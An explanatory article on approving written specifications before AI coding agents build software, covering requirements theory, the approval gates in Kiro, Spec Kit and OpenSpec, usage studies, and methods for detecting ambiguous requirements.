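# Approving Written Specifications Before AI Coding Agents Build the Software

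## What is being approved when a human signs off a specification?

In spec-driven development, an AI coding agent writes a program from a written specification. A coding agent, such as Cursor or Claude Code, is an AI system that plans, edits, runs and tests code across a project with little step-by-step help. The specification, or spec, states what the software must do and when the result counts as correct. Before writing the code, the agent often stops at an approval gate, where a human (the approver) reads the spec. Work continues only if the approver accepts it.

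Without a specification, a developer types a request into a chat window and corrects whatever comes back. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, a guide for practitioners, gives the example of a developer who asks an AI to "Add photo sharing to my app". The AI has to guess the file formats, the size limit and the permissions. A spec can state in a few sentences that photos must be JPEG or PNG, up to 10 MB, and that only the uploader can delete them. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, point out that the developer's intent disappears when the chat session ends, so teammates cannot review it and later agents cannot read it.

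It can be unclear what someone agrees to when they approve a spec, partly because several different documents go by similar names.

### Six documents and a turnstile

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use an example that helps to distinguish these terms. A zoo has bought a turnstile with a rotating barrier, a coin slot and an electric lock, and needs software to control it. The requirement in the table below is theirs. The specification is a simplified version of the rule their example leads to, and the other entries are invented to fit the example.

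| Document | What it contains | Example for the turnstile |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | An effect that people want in the world | Nobody enters the zoo without paying. |
| Specification | The behaviour the machine must show to the outside | Keep the barrier locked unless there have been more coins than pushes. |
| Design document | How the software will work inside: components, data, trade-offs | Store both counts in permanent memory, so that a power cut does not cost a visitor a paid entry. |
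| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take, in order | Write the counters, then the lock control, then try both on a simulated turnstile. |
| Task list | The plan cut into pieces that someone can finish and tick off | Task 2: add one to the coin count at each coin signal. |
| Acceptance test | A check that decides whether the customer takes the finished system | Insert one coin and push twice. The second push must fail. |

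An acceptance criterion is the condition behind such a test, here that one coin buys one push.

Usage in the field is looser than the table. Piskala, for instance, uses "plan" for architecture, data models and choice of technology, which is a design document in the terms above. "Requirement" is used even more loosely, and *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) lists three accepted meanings: a need that somebody perceives, a property the system shall have, and the written representation of either. The files that developers call specs also often mix intent with implementation details, as many of the practitioners studied by Agarwal and colleagues did in theirs.

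Jackson and Zave's distinction between a requirement and a specification matters most for the approver. A requirement concerns the world outside the machine. To become a specification, it must mention only what the machine can sense or affect directly, constrain only events that the machine controls, and let the machine decide what to do from what has already happened. For a zoo turnstile, "Nobody enters without paying" fails the first condition, because the turnstile has no signal for a person arriving inside the zoo. It can register coins and pushes, and it can lock and unlock. But it cannot make people insert coins, so it cannot enforce the rule that way either.

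### Validation and verification

Glinz defines validation as confirming that the documented requirements match what the people concerned need. Verification is confirming that a system fulfils its specification. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the engineer Barry Boehm (1984) with the well-known questions "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification.

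Verification and validation are easy to confuse. Piskala calls the last phase of spec-driven work "validate", although that phase checks whether the code meets the spec, which is verification. An approver who sees a feature marked as validated may therefore be looking at the results of tests derived from the spec, and those tests cannot show that the spec was a good idea.

Software can follow one document while violating another. NASA's *SWE-055*, the page on requirements validation in the agency's software engineering handbook, cites the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter as a lesson. A ground software file held data in English units. The interface documentation called for metric units, but according to the handbook, the requirements called for English ones. Checking the code against those requirements would not have revealed the conflict. To find it, someone had to compare the documents with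 each other and with what the spacecraft's navigators needed.

### Why a correct program can still fail

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the connection between these pieces its standard form in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Zave recalls that the two had been working on formal methods and felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood what requirements were. Their answer involves a third ingredient beside the requirement and the specification. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that takes its definitions from the paper, calls it domain knowledge: statements about how the world is, relevant to the project, that hold without the machine or in spite of it. With K for domain knowledge, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the relation is

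K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails". If the world is as K describes it, and the machine behaves as S demands, then R must follow.

For the turnstile the argument is short enough to give in full.

- K1: each push lets in at most one person, so entries never outnumber pushes.
- K2: nobody can push the barrier while it is locked.
- S: the machine keeps the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes has caught up with the number of coins.
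- R: entries never outnumber coins.

All the counts start at zero. By K2 a push can happen only while the barrier is unlocked, and by S the barrier is unlocked only while there have been fewer pushes than coins. So a push can at most bring the two numbers level, and pushes never exceed coins. By K1 entries never exceed pushes. Entries therefore never exceed coins, which is R. (R does not demand that coins and entries alternate. Jackson and Zave's customer wants a teacher to be able to pay for a whole group of children first.)

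Now suppose two teenagers can squeeze through on a single push. One Saturday, visitors insert 500 coins and push 500 times, but 20 of those pushes let in a pair, so the zoo has 520 visitors and 500 payments. The software satisfies S and passes every test against it, but R is not met. Debugging will not find the mistake, because it is in K1 and not in the program.

"Entails" is a deliberate choice over a plain "if K and S, then R". Jackson (1997) explains in *The meaning of requirements* that the if-then version would be one more claim about the world, which somebody would have to establish separately. Entailment is stricter because R has to follow from what K and S contain, with no further knowledge of the environment. An approver can use this as a test. If the argument from the spec to the desired result works only because the reader happens to know something about the zoo, part of K is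 missing from the page.

The best-known real case is an Airbus A320 that landed in the rain at Warsaw. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) present it in the same form in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, slides for a course at Waterloo. The requirement was that the pilot can engage reverse thrust if, and only if, the aircraft is moving on the runway. The software could not sense that movement directly, but it received pulses from the wheels, so the specification allowed reverse thrust only when there were pulses. It relied on two pieces of domain knowledge to meet the requirement: pulses occur exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The second was false on the wet runway, where the wheels slid over the water without turning. With no pulses, the software blocked reverse thrust as specified, and the aircraft overran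 the runway. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes only that the incident "might have resulted" from the false assumption, but the case illustrates the logic even if the accident had other causes.

### What the approver takes on

Someone who approves a specification is vouching that S describes the right behaviour for the machine and that K holds. Judging S includes judging R, since the behaviour is right only if it leads to something people want. Both judgements are part of validation. The code does not exist yet and does not appear in K, S ⊢ R.

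S is the written part, and a careful reader can check some of it by reading alone, but some problems are easy to miss. Jackson imagines a lift whose owner wants a passenger's request cancelled if that passenger gets out early. This rule is clear and easy to state formally, but an ordinary lift cannot detect who pressed which button or who left, so no software could carry it out without new equipment. An approver who considers only whether the rule is sensible will approve it.

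Domain knowledge (K) is harder to check, in part because so much of it is left unstated. Van Lamsweerde's example is an electronic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver then wants to move off. Starting the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the brake could release when the driver doesn't want to move. A document about handbrakes gives its reader little reason to think about air conditioning, and someone who knows cars is much more likely to catch the problem than someone who is good at reading specifications. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research literature, also describes validation as highly dependent on domain knowledge.

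K is also partly a forecast. Jackson insists that it must describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and notes that people's habits are especially hard to predict. Godfrey and colleagues have a level crossing that shows how this can go wrong with plain numbers. The specification is to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. The gate needs 10 seconds to come down, so the crossing is safe only if trains travel below 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. Say the railway later brings in trains that run at 30 metres per second. They cover the 200 metres in under seven seconds, and the gate is still on its way down. The specification and the code are the same as on the day of approval. (Godfrey and colleagues also ask whether the cars already on the tracks have time to clear, which is one more assumption that nobody had listed.)

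When K and S are not enough to establish R, Godfrey and colleagues allow three repairs: require more of the machine, assume more about the world, or weaken the requirement. Assuming more is tempting because it takes only a sentence, or nothing at all if nobody writes K down, and the document then looks complete. They advise weighing how likely each assumption is to fail, and how serious the consequences would be, before deciding whether the machine should guard against the failure. For the zoo, a few free entries may be cheaper than a better barrier, but the same reasoning would not be acceptable for the level crossing.

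Software can help prove that R follows from a given K and S, but whether K is true of a particular zoo is an empirical question. Godfrey and colleagues treat the formula as a guideline for this reason, since K and R describe a world that no model captures completely. Approval is therefore a judgment and not a proof, because the approver is vouching that K is true of the zoo, which logic alone can't establish.

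By design, the programmer will not catch a mistake in K after the signature. Jackson describes a specification as a text that lets programmers reason about the software without mentioning the environment or the customer's requirement. This division of labour is convenient, but it means that a builder who works strictly from S, whether human or agent, has no reason to ask about thin teenagers.

### Why specifications went away and came back

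The idea of specifying software before building it is about five decades old, and people have doubted it for about as long. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) begins its history with Winston Royce, who argued in 1970 that a strict sequence of phases was broken because testing was the first time people experienced the requirements instead of just analysing them. By then, gaps in the analysis were expensive to fix. Boehm's spiral model of the late 1980s added prototypes and risk analysis during development. In the late 1990s, the Agile movement went further and cut requirements down to user stories, which are short notes on what a user needs and why. It relied on developers' expertise to make up for the missing analysis. In the terms used above, much of K moved from documents into developers' heads.

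Agarwal and colleagues give three reasons specification-first work was hard to sustain: specifications took a lot of effort to write, they went stale as the software changed, and it was difficult to trace which code implemented which statement. For many projects, the code was the only description of the software that anyone trusted.

Coding agents changed the first of these. An agent can work from ordinary prose, so a spec no longer has to be in a formal language, and a developer can draft one in minutes in conversation with the agent that will implement it. Agarwal and colleagues found spec files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them first added in 2025 or later. Breaux and Singhal see software development moving back towards planning. In their view, writing code now takes less effort and engineers see less of the resulting code, so more of their work goes into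 specifying what they want and checking the result.

The other two problems may remain. A spec drafted in five minutes goes out of date as easily as one drafted in five weeks, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether prose specs for agents will avoid the old problems. Quick drafting may also create a new one. A person who spent weeks on a specification spent some of that time finding out about the turnstile and the fence, whereas an agent can produce the same pages without anyone having looked. Breaux and Singhal argue that language models are likely to do badly on tacit knowledge, the things people know but never write down, because such knowledge is scarce in the text that models learn from. They infer this from how accuracy varies with training data and did not test it on specifications, but it is consistent with the problem here. The local facts in K are the least likely to be in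 a draft, and the approver may be the only person in the process who could supply them.

Two questions about approval remain. The first is whether people can judge a specification more reliably than a step-by-step plan. Readers of a plan have to work out the result from the agent's steps, whereas a specification states the result but depends on a K that may not be written down. The second question is how much of what the approver accepted is lost by the time the code is written.

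## How do Kiro, Spec Kit and OpenSpec ask for approval?

The tool partly determines whether an approver gets to judge a specification. Amazon's Kiro normally stops after each document until the user confirms it. GitHub's Spec Kit is a set of commands, and work moves on when the user runs the next one. Fission AI's OpenSpec never requires approval. With all three, the agent usually drafts the documents from a short request and the human reads them.

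Suppose a developer runs a website and wants people who forget their password to receive an email with a link for choosing a new one. The request fits in one sentence, and the agent has to turn it into something a person can approve. (The extracts below are invented, but they follow Kiro's format.)

### Kiro: three files, two confirmations

In the standard version, which Amazon sets out in Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, Kiro turns the request into a file called requirements.md. This file contains user stories and acceptance criteria, including edge cases and errors. Kiro writes the criteria in EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which is a set of sentence templates. Three criteria for the password-reset email might be:

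1. WHEN a user requests a password reset THE SYSTEM SHALL email a reset link to the user's registered address.
2. WHEN 30 minutes have passed THE SYSTEM SHALL expire the reset link.
3. WHEN a user opens a valid reset link and enters a new password THE SYSTEM SHALL replace the old password.

In Kiro's *Feature Specs*, Amazon calls requirements in this form unambiguous, but two readers can still disagree about when the 30 minutes begin.

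The developer can edit the file, ask for changes, or have Kiro search it for contradictions and gaps. Once the developer confirms the requirements, Kiro writes design.md, which covers components, data models, error handling and a testing strategy. Part of it might read:

> Each reset link contains a random token. The reset_tokens table stores a scrambled copy of the token, the user's ID and the creation time. The server passes the email to the existing mail queue. When someone opens a link, the server looks up the token and rejects it if it is more than 30 minutes old.

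The developer confirms the design too, and Kiro writes tasks.md:

1. Create the reset_tokens table. (Criteria 1, 2)
2. Build the request form and send the email through the mail queue. (Criterion 1)
3. Build the page for choosing a new password, and reject expired links. (Criteria 2, 3)
4. Write tests for all three criteria. (Criteria 1, 2, 3)

A reader can use the references in brackets to check for criteria that have no task. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025), an engineer's review of three such tools, describes similar references in Kiro's own task lists.

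In Kiro, the developer gives the last approval by starting the work, either running tasks one at a time or pressing a button that runs them all. According to Kiro's *Best practices*, the button runs only the tasks marked as required, so if the tests in task 4 are labeled "optional", the agent builds the feature without them. Kiro also works on independent tasks at the same time. Complex specs that used to take 60 to 90 minutes now take about 15, according to Kiro's *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*, so the developer has less time to notice a mistake and stop the run.

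When the developer refers to a spec in a later chat, Kiro gives the agent all three files. A developer who read the criteria closely but skipped the design has therefore approved material they don't know about. If the requirements change after the design is written, the developer edits requirements.md and clicks "Refine", and Kiro updates the design and tasks to match. The developer then needs to read the design again, because the agent will use the updated version instead of the one they confirmed.

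### Other routes through Kiro

Kiro also offers a *Design-First Workflow*, which reverses the first two phases. The developer confirms an architecture, or a more detailed design with pseudocode, and Kiro derives requirements from it. Amazon recommends this order for projects with strict technical limits and says it guarantees feasible requirements, but feasible requirements can still be wrong. If the site's mail queue sends messages only once an hour, requirements derived from that design might let a reset link last two hours, when the security team may have wanted 30 minutes. The two documents will agree because Kiro derived one from the other, so comparing them won't reveal the problem to an approver.

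Bugs have their own format. Böckeler tried Kiro on a small bug in September 2025 and found the full sequence far too heavy. Kiro now has bugfix specs, which replace requirements.md with a file called bugfix.md. Kiro's *Bugfix Specs* divides that file into current, expected and unchanged behaviour. Say reset links stop working after three minutes instead of 30. The file might then contain these lines:

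- Current: WHEN a user opens a ten-minute-old link THEN the system rejects it.
- Expected: WHEN a user opens a ten-minute-old link THEN the system SHALL accept it.
- Unchanged: WHEN a user opens a two-hour-old link THEN the system SHALL CONTINUE TO reject it.

The third line is useful to an approver because it limits the agent, which could otherwise fix the bug by removing the expiry check. Kiro then looks for the cause in the code, proposes a fix in design.md and plans property-based tests for all three kinds of behaviour. These tests check a general rule against many generated inputs. Kiro's *Specs* lists property-based testing only for the desktop editor, although bugfix specs also run on the command line and the web.

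Quick Spec, a mode Amazon describes in Kiro's *Quick Spec*, removes the confirmations. The agent first asks about scope, constraints and edge cases, then writes all three files in one go and takes the developer to the finished task list. The developer can still read and edit everything before starting the work, but Kiro doesn't pause for this review.

The agent's questions may draw out missing facts about the project better than an approval gate does, because a developer may find it easier to answer a question than to notice what a polished document leaves out. But the agent can only ask about gaps it has identified, so an assumption that neither it nor the developer has considered goes into the files unquestioned.

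Amazon recommends Quick Spec for prototypes and familiar features, and the gated version for unfamiliar or compliance-sensitive work. It also suggests Quick Spec to people who rarely edit the requirements or design in the standard flow. This makes sense if they rarely edit because the drafts are good. But some may rarely edit because they rarely read the drafts, and Quick Spec removes the two points where they might have started reading. Amazon recommends running the automatic requirements analysis after a Quick Spec session, since nobody has reviewed the text by then.

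### Spec Kit: the next command is the approval

Spec Kit has no coding agent of its own and works with many others. In May 2026, GitHub counted 30 of them, and the project had more than 96,000 stars. *Spec-driven development with AI*, the GitHub post that launched the toolkit, described four phases and told users not to move on from a phase until they had fully validated its result. The current process, described in GitHub's *Quick Start Guide*, has nine commands.

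| Command | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| constitution | Writes down principles for the whole project | Supplies them, once per project |
| specify | Drafts spec.md | Describes what to build and why, without technology |
| clarify | Asks about gaps and puts the answers into the spec | Answers |
| plan | Writes the design documents | Chooses the technology and architecture |
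| checklist | Lists quality checks for the requirements | Ticks the ones the requirements pass |
| tasks | Breaks the design into ordered tasks | Reads the list |
| analyze | Reports conflicts between spec, plan and tasks, without changing them | Has the problems fixed, then runs it again |
| implement | Carries out the tasks | Decides whether to continue if checks are still open |
| converge | Compares the code with the documents and adds tasks for what is missing | Runs implement again if there are new tasks |

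A shorter path for small features skips the clarify, checklist and analyze steps. GitHub, like Piskala, calls the design document the "plan", and the step-by-step plan is in the task list.

None of Spec Kit's commands before implement asks the user to accept a document. Agarwal and colleagues summarise the approval rule as "User runs each step". A developer accepts the spec by running the plan command, even if they haven't opened it. The implement command comes closest to an approval gate, because it checks the checklists and asks whether to continue if any box is empty. The reviewer ticks the custom checklists, but the specify and clarify commands maintain a built-in one, so a full set of ticks on that one doesn't show that a person checked anything.

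GitHub's *Workflows* also includes a ready-made sequence with real gates, the Full SDD Cycle (SDD stands for spec-driven development). It runs the commands automatically and pauses after the spec and again after the plan so the user can approve or reject. A rejection ends the run. It doesn't pause after the task list, so once the user approves the plan, there are no more gates before the agent writes the code. A gate shows only its own message and any file the workflow's author attached. The built-in gates have no file attached, so the user sees a one-line request to review the spec and has to open spec.md separately.

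Projects can change these gates or remove the human from them. One of GitHub's examples, named "skip-plan-review", replaces the second gate with an automatic command. A custom gate can also read its verdict from a setting. If someone made "approve" the default before the spec was written, the gate approves the spec without asking anyone. This is convenient for unattended runs, but the recorded result is still "approve", so an auditor would have to check the workflow's settings to learn whether a person approved the spec.

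Each phase produces a file that the next phase uses, but the Full SDD Cycle also passes the user's original request to every command. Suppose the developer asked for a reset link that lasts an hour, and the approver changed this to 30 minutes in spec.md before approving. The planning command then receives both the corrected spec and the original request. The agent may well follow the spec, but an approver who has changed a number should check that the plan uses the new one.

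### OpenSpec: approving a change to a larger document

OpenSpec separates capability specs from change specs. Agarwal and colleagues explain that a capability spec describes how one part of the system behaves, and a change spec covers one piece of work. For the password-reset email, the project might already have a capability spec for user accounts in the folder openspec/specs/. The new work gets its own folder under openspec/changes/, with a proposal, a task list, usually a design, and a change spec that lists the three criteria as added requirements. When the work is complete, OpenSpec merges the criteria into the user-accounts spec and moves the change to an archive.

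OpenSpec does not require a person to approve any of this. Its verify command checks the implementation against the change, but only when somebody runs it. Agarwal and colleagues collected 93,307 OpenSpec proposals from public repositories but only 79,459 design files, so roughly one change in seven seems to have gone ahead without a design to approve.

A change spec helps an approver by containing only what is new, but the new text may conflict with something outside it. Suppose the user-accounts spec says that only an administrator can restore access after five failed logins. The three criteria for the reset email look harmless on their own, but combined with the older rule they leave it unclear whether a locked-out user can get back in by resetting the password. Someone who reads only the change has no reason to ask about this. The merge then puts both rules in the same lasting document,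 although the approver may never have seen them together.

Archived changes also stay among the project's working files, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that an agent may pick up outdated intentions from them. In the 266 repositories they examined closely, archived changes outnumber capability specs by 19,067 to 6,644, because every change adds files while each capability keeps a single spec.

### How long an approved spec stays in force

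The tools also differ in what happens to a document after the agent has built from it. Böckeler distinguished three levels in October 2025. At the spec-first level, a developer writes a spec for one task and may throw it away afterwards. At the spec-anchored level, developers keep the spec and edit it whenever the feature changes. At the spec-as-source level, people edit only the spec, never the code.

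If the team wants a different expiry time for the reset email next year, a spec-first project would need a new spec, because the original approval covered only one job. In a spec-anchored project, the team would edit criterion 2, and the approver could compare the old and new wording. At the spec-as-source level, people would make only this edit, and a tool would regenerate the code.

Böckeler's example of the last level was Tessl, a framework then in private beta that was exploring the idea. Each Tessl spec corresponded to one code file, which began with the comment "GENERATED FROM SPEC - DO NOT EDIT". Even with such a narrow spec, Böckeler got different code from the same text on different runs and had to keep adding detail to make the results more repeatable. At this level, anyone who approves a spec without also checking the code is approving whatever code the next run generates.

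Böckeler compares this with model-driven development, an older practice in which teams generated code from diagrams or special-purpose languages. It never caught on for business applications, which Böckeler attributes to too much overhead and too many constraints. But its formal notation had one benefit for approvers, because software could help the author write a complete and consistent spec. Authors lose much of that help when they write specs in ordinary prose.

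Böckeler judged both Kiro and Spec Kit to be mostly spec-first, despite GitHub's talk of living specifications. Both tools have since changed. Amazon now explains how to update a Kiro spec as a feature evolves, and Agarwal and colleagues class it as a living spec. GitHub leaves the choice to the team, and its *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* lists three options: freeze each spec as a historical record, maintain it as a living contract, or revise the documents to reflect discoveries in the code. The third is the least comfortable for an approver, because the agent's work can then become a reason to rewrite the text that was supposed to govern it. OpenSpec comes closest to spec-anchored by design, since its capability specs are kept after the changes are complete.

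### Who uses these tools, and for what

Most of the evidence on how people use these tools comes from the study by Agarwal and colleagues. They interviewed 21 practitioners between May and September 2026, eight of whom had built and released a tool of their own. They also coded Reddit posts and comments, 99 of which were relevant to the practice. On GitHub, they found 470,795 spec files in 73,030 public repositories, with Kiro's differently named files counted separately. To identify projects with sustained use, they narrowed these to the 266 repositories that had a recognised tool, an open-source licence, at least ten stars and at least ten commits to the specs.

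The repository counts overstate deliberate adoption, because one account belonging to the app generator caffeine.ai produced 13,749 of the 73,030 repositories. Growth has still been quick, and 92% of the spec files first appeared in 2026. Kiro requirements documents exist in 12,497 repositories, Spec Kit files in 10,619 and OpenSpec files in 8,926. In the filtered sample the order reverses, with 165 repositories for OpenSpec, 71 for Spec Kit and 13 for Kiro.

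Of the 171 Kiro repositories that had enough stars and a licence, only 13 also had ten commits to their specs, compared with 266 of 1,031 for all tools together. This gap probably reflects both how long people keep using each tool and how the tool files its specs, and the counts can't separate the two. OpenSpec creates new spec files for every change and moves them afterwards, so an OpenSpec project reaches ten commits sooner than a Kiro project that keeps one spec per feature. The sample is also weak evidence about companies, whose repositories are mostly private.

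The interviews show that approval in practice differs from what the tools prescribe. Seven participants approved each phase of every change. Ten approved the spec and then let agents build with little supervision, relying on tests and reviewer agents. Three specified a whole system before any code existed, in some cases over months. The choice of tool did not determine which approach a participant took. Of the eight OpenSpec users, four approved each phase, although the tool doesn't ask for it, and three approved only the spec.

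Most participants also skipped specs for some of their work, typically small tasks, bugs and one-off scripts. Eight decided by the size or complexity of the task and seven by its risk or uncertainty. Those who had built tools leaned towards risk, while those who only used them leaned towards size. The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Changing the expiry time of a password reset link from 30 minutes to 30 days is a tiny task, so a developer who goes by size would ask for it directly in the chat. A developer who goes by risk would write a spec, because anyone who later gets into the user's mailbox could take over the account.

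Urgency can override either rule. One participant said of emergency fixes that "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow".

The files fit these accounts. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model label 1,000 specs by purpose, allowing several labels for each. They estimate that 82% of specs in the sample describe new features and 16.5% describe fixes. OpenSpec accounts for 78% of the files in the sample, so the figures describe its users best. They suggest that people mostly approve specs when a feature is new, and that many later changes to its behaviour reach the code without anyone approving a document.

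## Where are written requirements ambiguous, and can software detect it?

Under criterion 2 for the password-reset email, the link expires after 30 minutes. One developer may count from when the user asks for the email, and another from when it arrives. If delivery takes 35 minutes, the first developer's link expires before the user sees it, while the second developer's still has 30 minutes left. Criterion 1 sends the link to the user's "registered address", and readers may disagree about whether someone who signed up but never confirmed an address counts as a registered user.

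Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, define when such a difference matters for code. Let I and I′ be two plausible interpretations of a requirement, and let F_I(x) be the output that interpretation I calls for on input x. The requirement is ambiguous if some pair of plausible interpretations and some input x give

F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x)

For criterion 2, one such x is a user who opens the link 40 minutes after the request and five minutes after delivery. Two readings that always lead to the same output don't count as an ambiguity.

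### Five kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | Return the strings that contain the pattern. | The pattern may be a literal piece of text or a formula that matches many texts. |
| Sentence structure | Email suspended customers and suppliers. | Perhaps only the customers have to be suspended, perhaps the suppliers too. |
| Reference | Sort the list and return the unique elements in it. | "It" may be the sorted list or the original one. |
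| Vagueness | The search must be fast. | One reader accepts two seconds and another expects a tenth of a second. |
| Contradiction | Remove a record when its owner deletes it. Keep deleted records for audit. | No program can do both, so each developer bends a different rule. |

An instruction can also be ambiguous when every word in it is simple. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could follow this instruction by keeping one copy of each number, which returns 1, 2, 3, 4, or by removing every number that appears more than once, which returns 1, 3, 4.

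Some requirements are ambiguous because readers bring different knowledge and expectations to them. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) calls this "pragmatic ambiguity". "Registered user" is probably an example, since a marketing team may count everyone who ever filled in the registration form, and a security team only those who confirmed their address.

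Requirements often contain phrases that can be read in more than one way. In the documents that Ezzini collected for a doctoral thesis, 21% of requirements needed an ambiguity check because of how they joined phrases, as in "suspended customers and suppliers", where the suppliers may or may not be suspended too. A separate check was needed in 26% of requirements for phrases such as "contact customers with overdue invoices", where the invoices may belong to the customers or be what the system sends. These figures cover all requirements worth checking, many of which may cause no trouble.

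### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Researchers call an ambiguity innocuous if all readers interpret it the same way, and nocuous if they interpret it differently. Chantree, Willis and colleagues built their detection work on this distinction. Grammar alone can't show whether an ambiguity is nocuous, because that depends on who reads it.

The worst ambiguity is the kind nobody notices. *TAPHSIR* (2022), which presents a tool for checking pronouns, calls ambiguity unacknowledged when readers all find a requirement clear but understand it differently. An approver can find criterion 2 perfectly clear and still not know how the agent will read it. Asking a colleague to say when the link stops working, without discussing it first, would be a better test than rereading the sentence.

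An ambiguity that is harmless within a team may cause problems when a coding agent reads the requirements. In *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer, Méndez Fernández et al., 2016), practitioners at a German software company saw little risk in the word "should" because their developers understood it as an instruction. But a practitioner interviewed for *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing et al., 2026) said their team writes "must" because a coding agent may treat "should" as optional. This is one team's experience and not a measurement, but the practice takes little effort to follow.

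### Does EARS solve the problem?

At least two of the three password-reset criteria are ambiguous, despite Amazon's claim for the format.

EARS gives the trigger, the system and the response fixed places in the sentence, which makes it clearer what causes what. But it does not control the words that fill those places. "WHEN 30 minutes have passed" is a well-formed trigger with no starting point. Amazon's sample in the Kiro documentation begins "WHEN a user submits valid registration data", then covers invalid and duplicate email addresses but not what makes a password valid. To repair criterion 2, someone has to add "since the server accepted the request", a fix that would work equally well in ordinary prose.

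*Requirements analysis*, a post by Amazon's engineers about a newer Kiro feature, starts from five EARS criteria for deleting a property from a platform. The second requires removing the record and the fourth requires keeping it for audit, so they contradict each other. The fifth describes an error but uses WHEN, although EARS reserves IF and THEN for errors. According to the post, rewriting cannot rule out ambiguity completely.

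Software can check whether a sentence follows the template. Femmer and colleagues cite a tool called RETA that did this with high accuracy, but criterion 2 would pass such a check. Neat formatting may also make approvers less careful. Breaux and Singhal point to research in which people trusted information more when it took less effort to read, whether or not it was valid. That EARS has this effect on approvers is a plausible guess.

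### Word lists and trained classifiers

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its warnings that point to real faults, and recall is the share of real faults it finds.

The simplest detectors look for suspicious words. Femmer and colleagues call these "requirements smells", by analogy with signs of trouble in code. Their tool labels each word with its part of speech, reduces it to its dictionary form and compares it with lists based on an international standard. It flags vague pronouns, comparatives, superlatives, negative words and loopholes such as "as far as possible". On requirements from three companies and a university course, its precision averaged 59% and its recall 82%.

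The researchers also showed 20 warnings to practitioners at one of the companies. The practitioners considered 13 relevant, had been unaware of nine, and would act on ten. Some of the rest were innocuous in the sense above. In one case, the researchers couldn't tell what "their" referred to, but both practitioners could because they knew the system.

Precision also depends heavily on who decides what counts as a real fault. Femmer and colleagues describe an earlier tool whose precision was 34% when judged against experts' own markings and 97% when judged against a standard that mostly followed written guidelines. A tool can be excellent at enforcing a style guide but much worse at finding the problems people care about. A smell detector would probably report nothing in the password-reset email, because neither "30 minutes" nor "registered" fits its categories.

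Some classifiers are trained to predict whether readers will disagree about what a sentence means. In the work on joined phrases, several readers first interpreted each sentence, which showed where they disagreed. *Predictive Models in Software Engineering* (2020) describes a later version that built a classifier from clues about word use, such as how often two words appear together. If "customers" and "suppliers" often do, readers of "suspended customers and suppliers" are likely to apply "suspended" to both. Femmer and colleagues put the precision of the original approach mostly between 54% and 75%.

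Researchers have also built software to detect ambiguous pronouns. *Natural Language Requirements Testability Measurement Based on Requirement Smells* (2024) describes a classifier that used 17 features, and experts labelled 200 cases to evaluate it. *TAPHSIR* reports 100% recall for its pronoun checks, including cases that readers hadn't noticed. That is impressive only if precision is also decent, since a tool that flagged every pronoun would also have 100% recall.

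### Asking a language model

A language model can check a requirement for ambiguity directly, using its meaning as well as suspicious words. However, it is hard to keep the model from flagging clear sentences as ambiguous.

Yang and colleagues made four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 small programming tasks, then asked models whether a given text was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 often caught more than 96% of the ambiguous texts, but precision stayed around 50% for all the models. A model that labeled every text ambiguous would catch all the ambiguous ones and, if half the texts were ambiguous, would also have 50% precision, so high recall here is little evidence that a model can detect ambiguity.

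The result would be worse on a real specification, where presumably most criteria are fine. A judge with 96% recall and 50% precision on an evenly mixed test must have flagged about 96% of the clear texts too. If 10 of a specification's 100 criteria were harmfully ambiguous, that judge would raise about 10 correct warnings and 86 false ones. The models in the study date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones may be much better, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector tested on an unusually faulty set of texts.

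Specialised systems have done better. *ClarifySTL* (2026) translates requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for how signals change over time, and has separate detectors for vagueness and ambiguity. The ambiguity detector reached 91.3% precision and 93.1% recall on one set of requirements, though this is a narrow field with a restricted kind of sentence. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* tested two specification documents and reached a best recall of 75% for pragmatic ambiguity, using a small model, GPT-4o-mini.

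### Translating the same sentence several times

Another approach doesn't ask the model whether a sentence is ambiguous. It has the model translate the sentence repeatedly and compares the results.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes a check for ambiguity in 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. A language model independently translated each requirement into five logical formulas. A solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can all be true at once, then looked for a situation that one formula allowed and another ruled out. For a temperature range of 33 to 40 °C, for example, it could return exactly 40 °C, because some formulas included the limit and others didn't. The model used such cases to rewrite the requirement, and the cycle repeated until all five formulas allowed the same situations.

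This procedure flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, and all 12 had a single translation after rewriting. But that agreement only shows that the model now reads the sentence one way. If the rewrite includes 40 °C and the engineers meant to exclude it, every translation will agree on the wrong limit, so a person still has to check the new wording. Nor is there a recall figure, because nobody had established which of the 64 were truly ambiguous. (Hall and Eiers did alter requirements on purpose, and the solver detected 249 of 256 alterations. This tests whether the formulas respond to changes in meaning, which is a different matter.)

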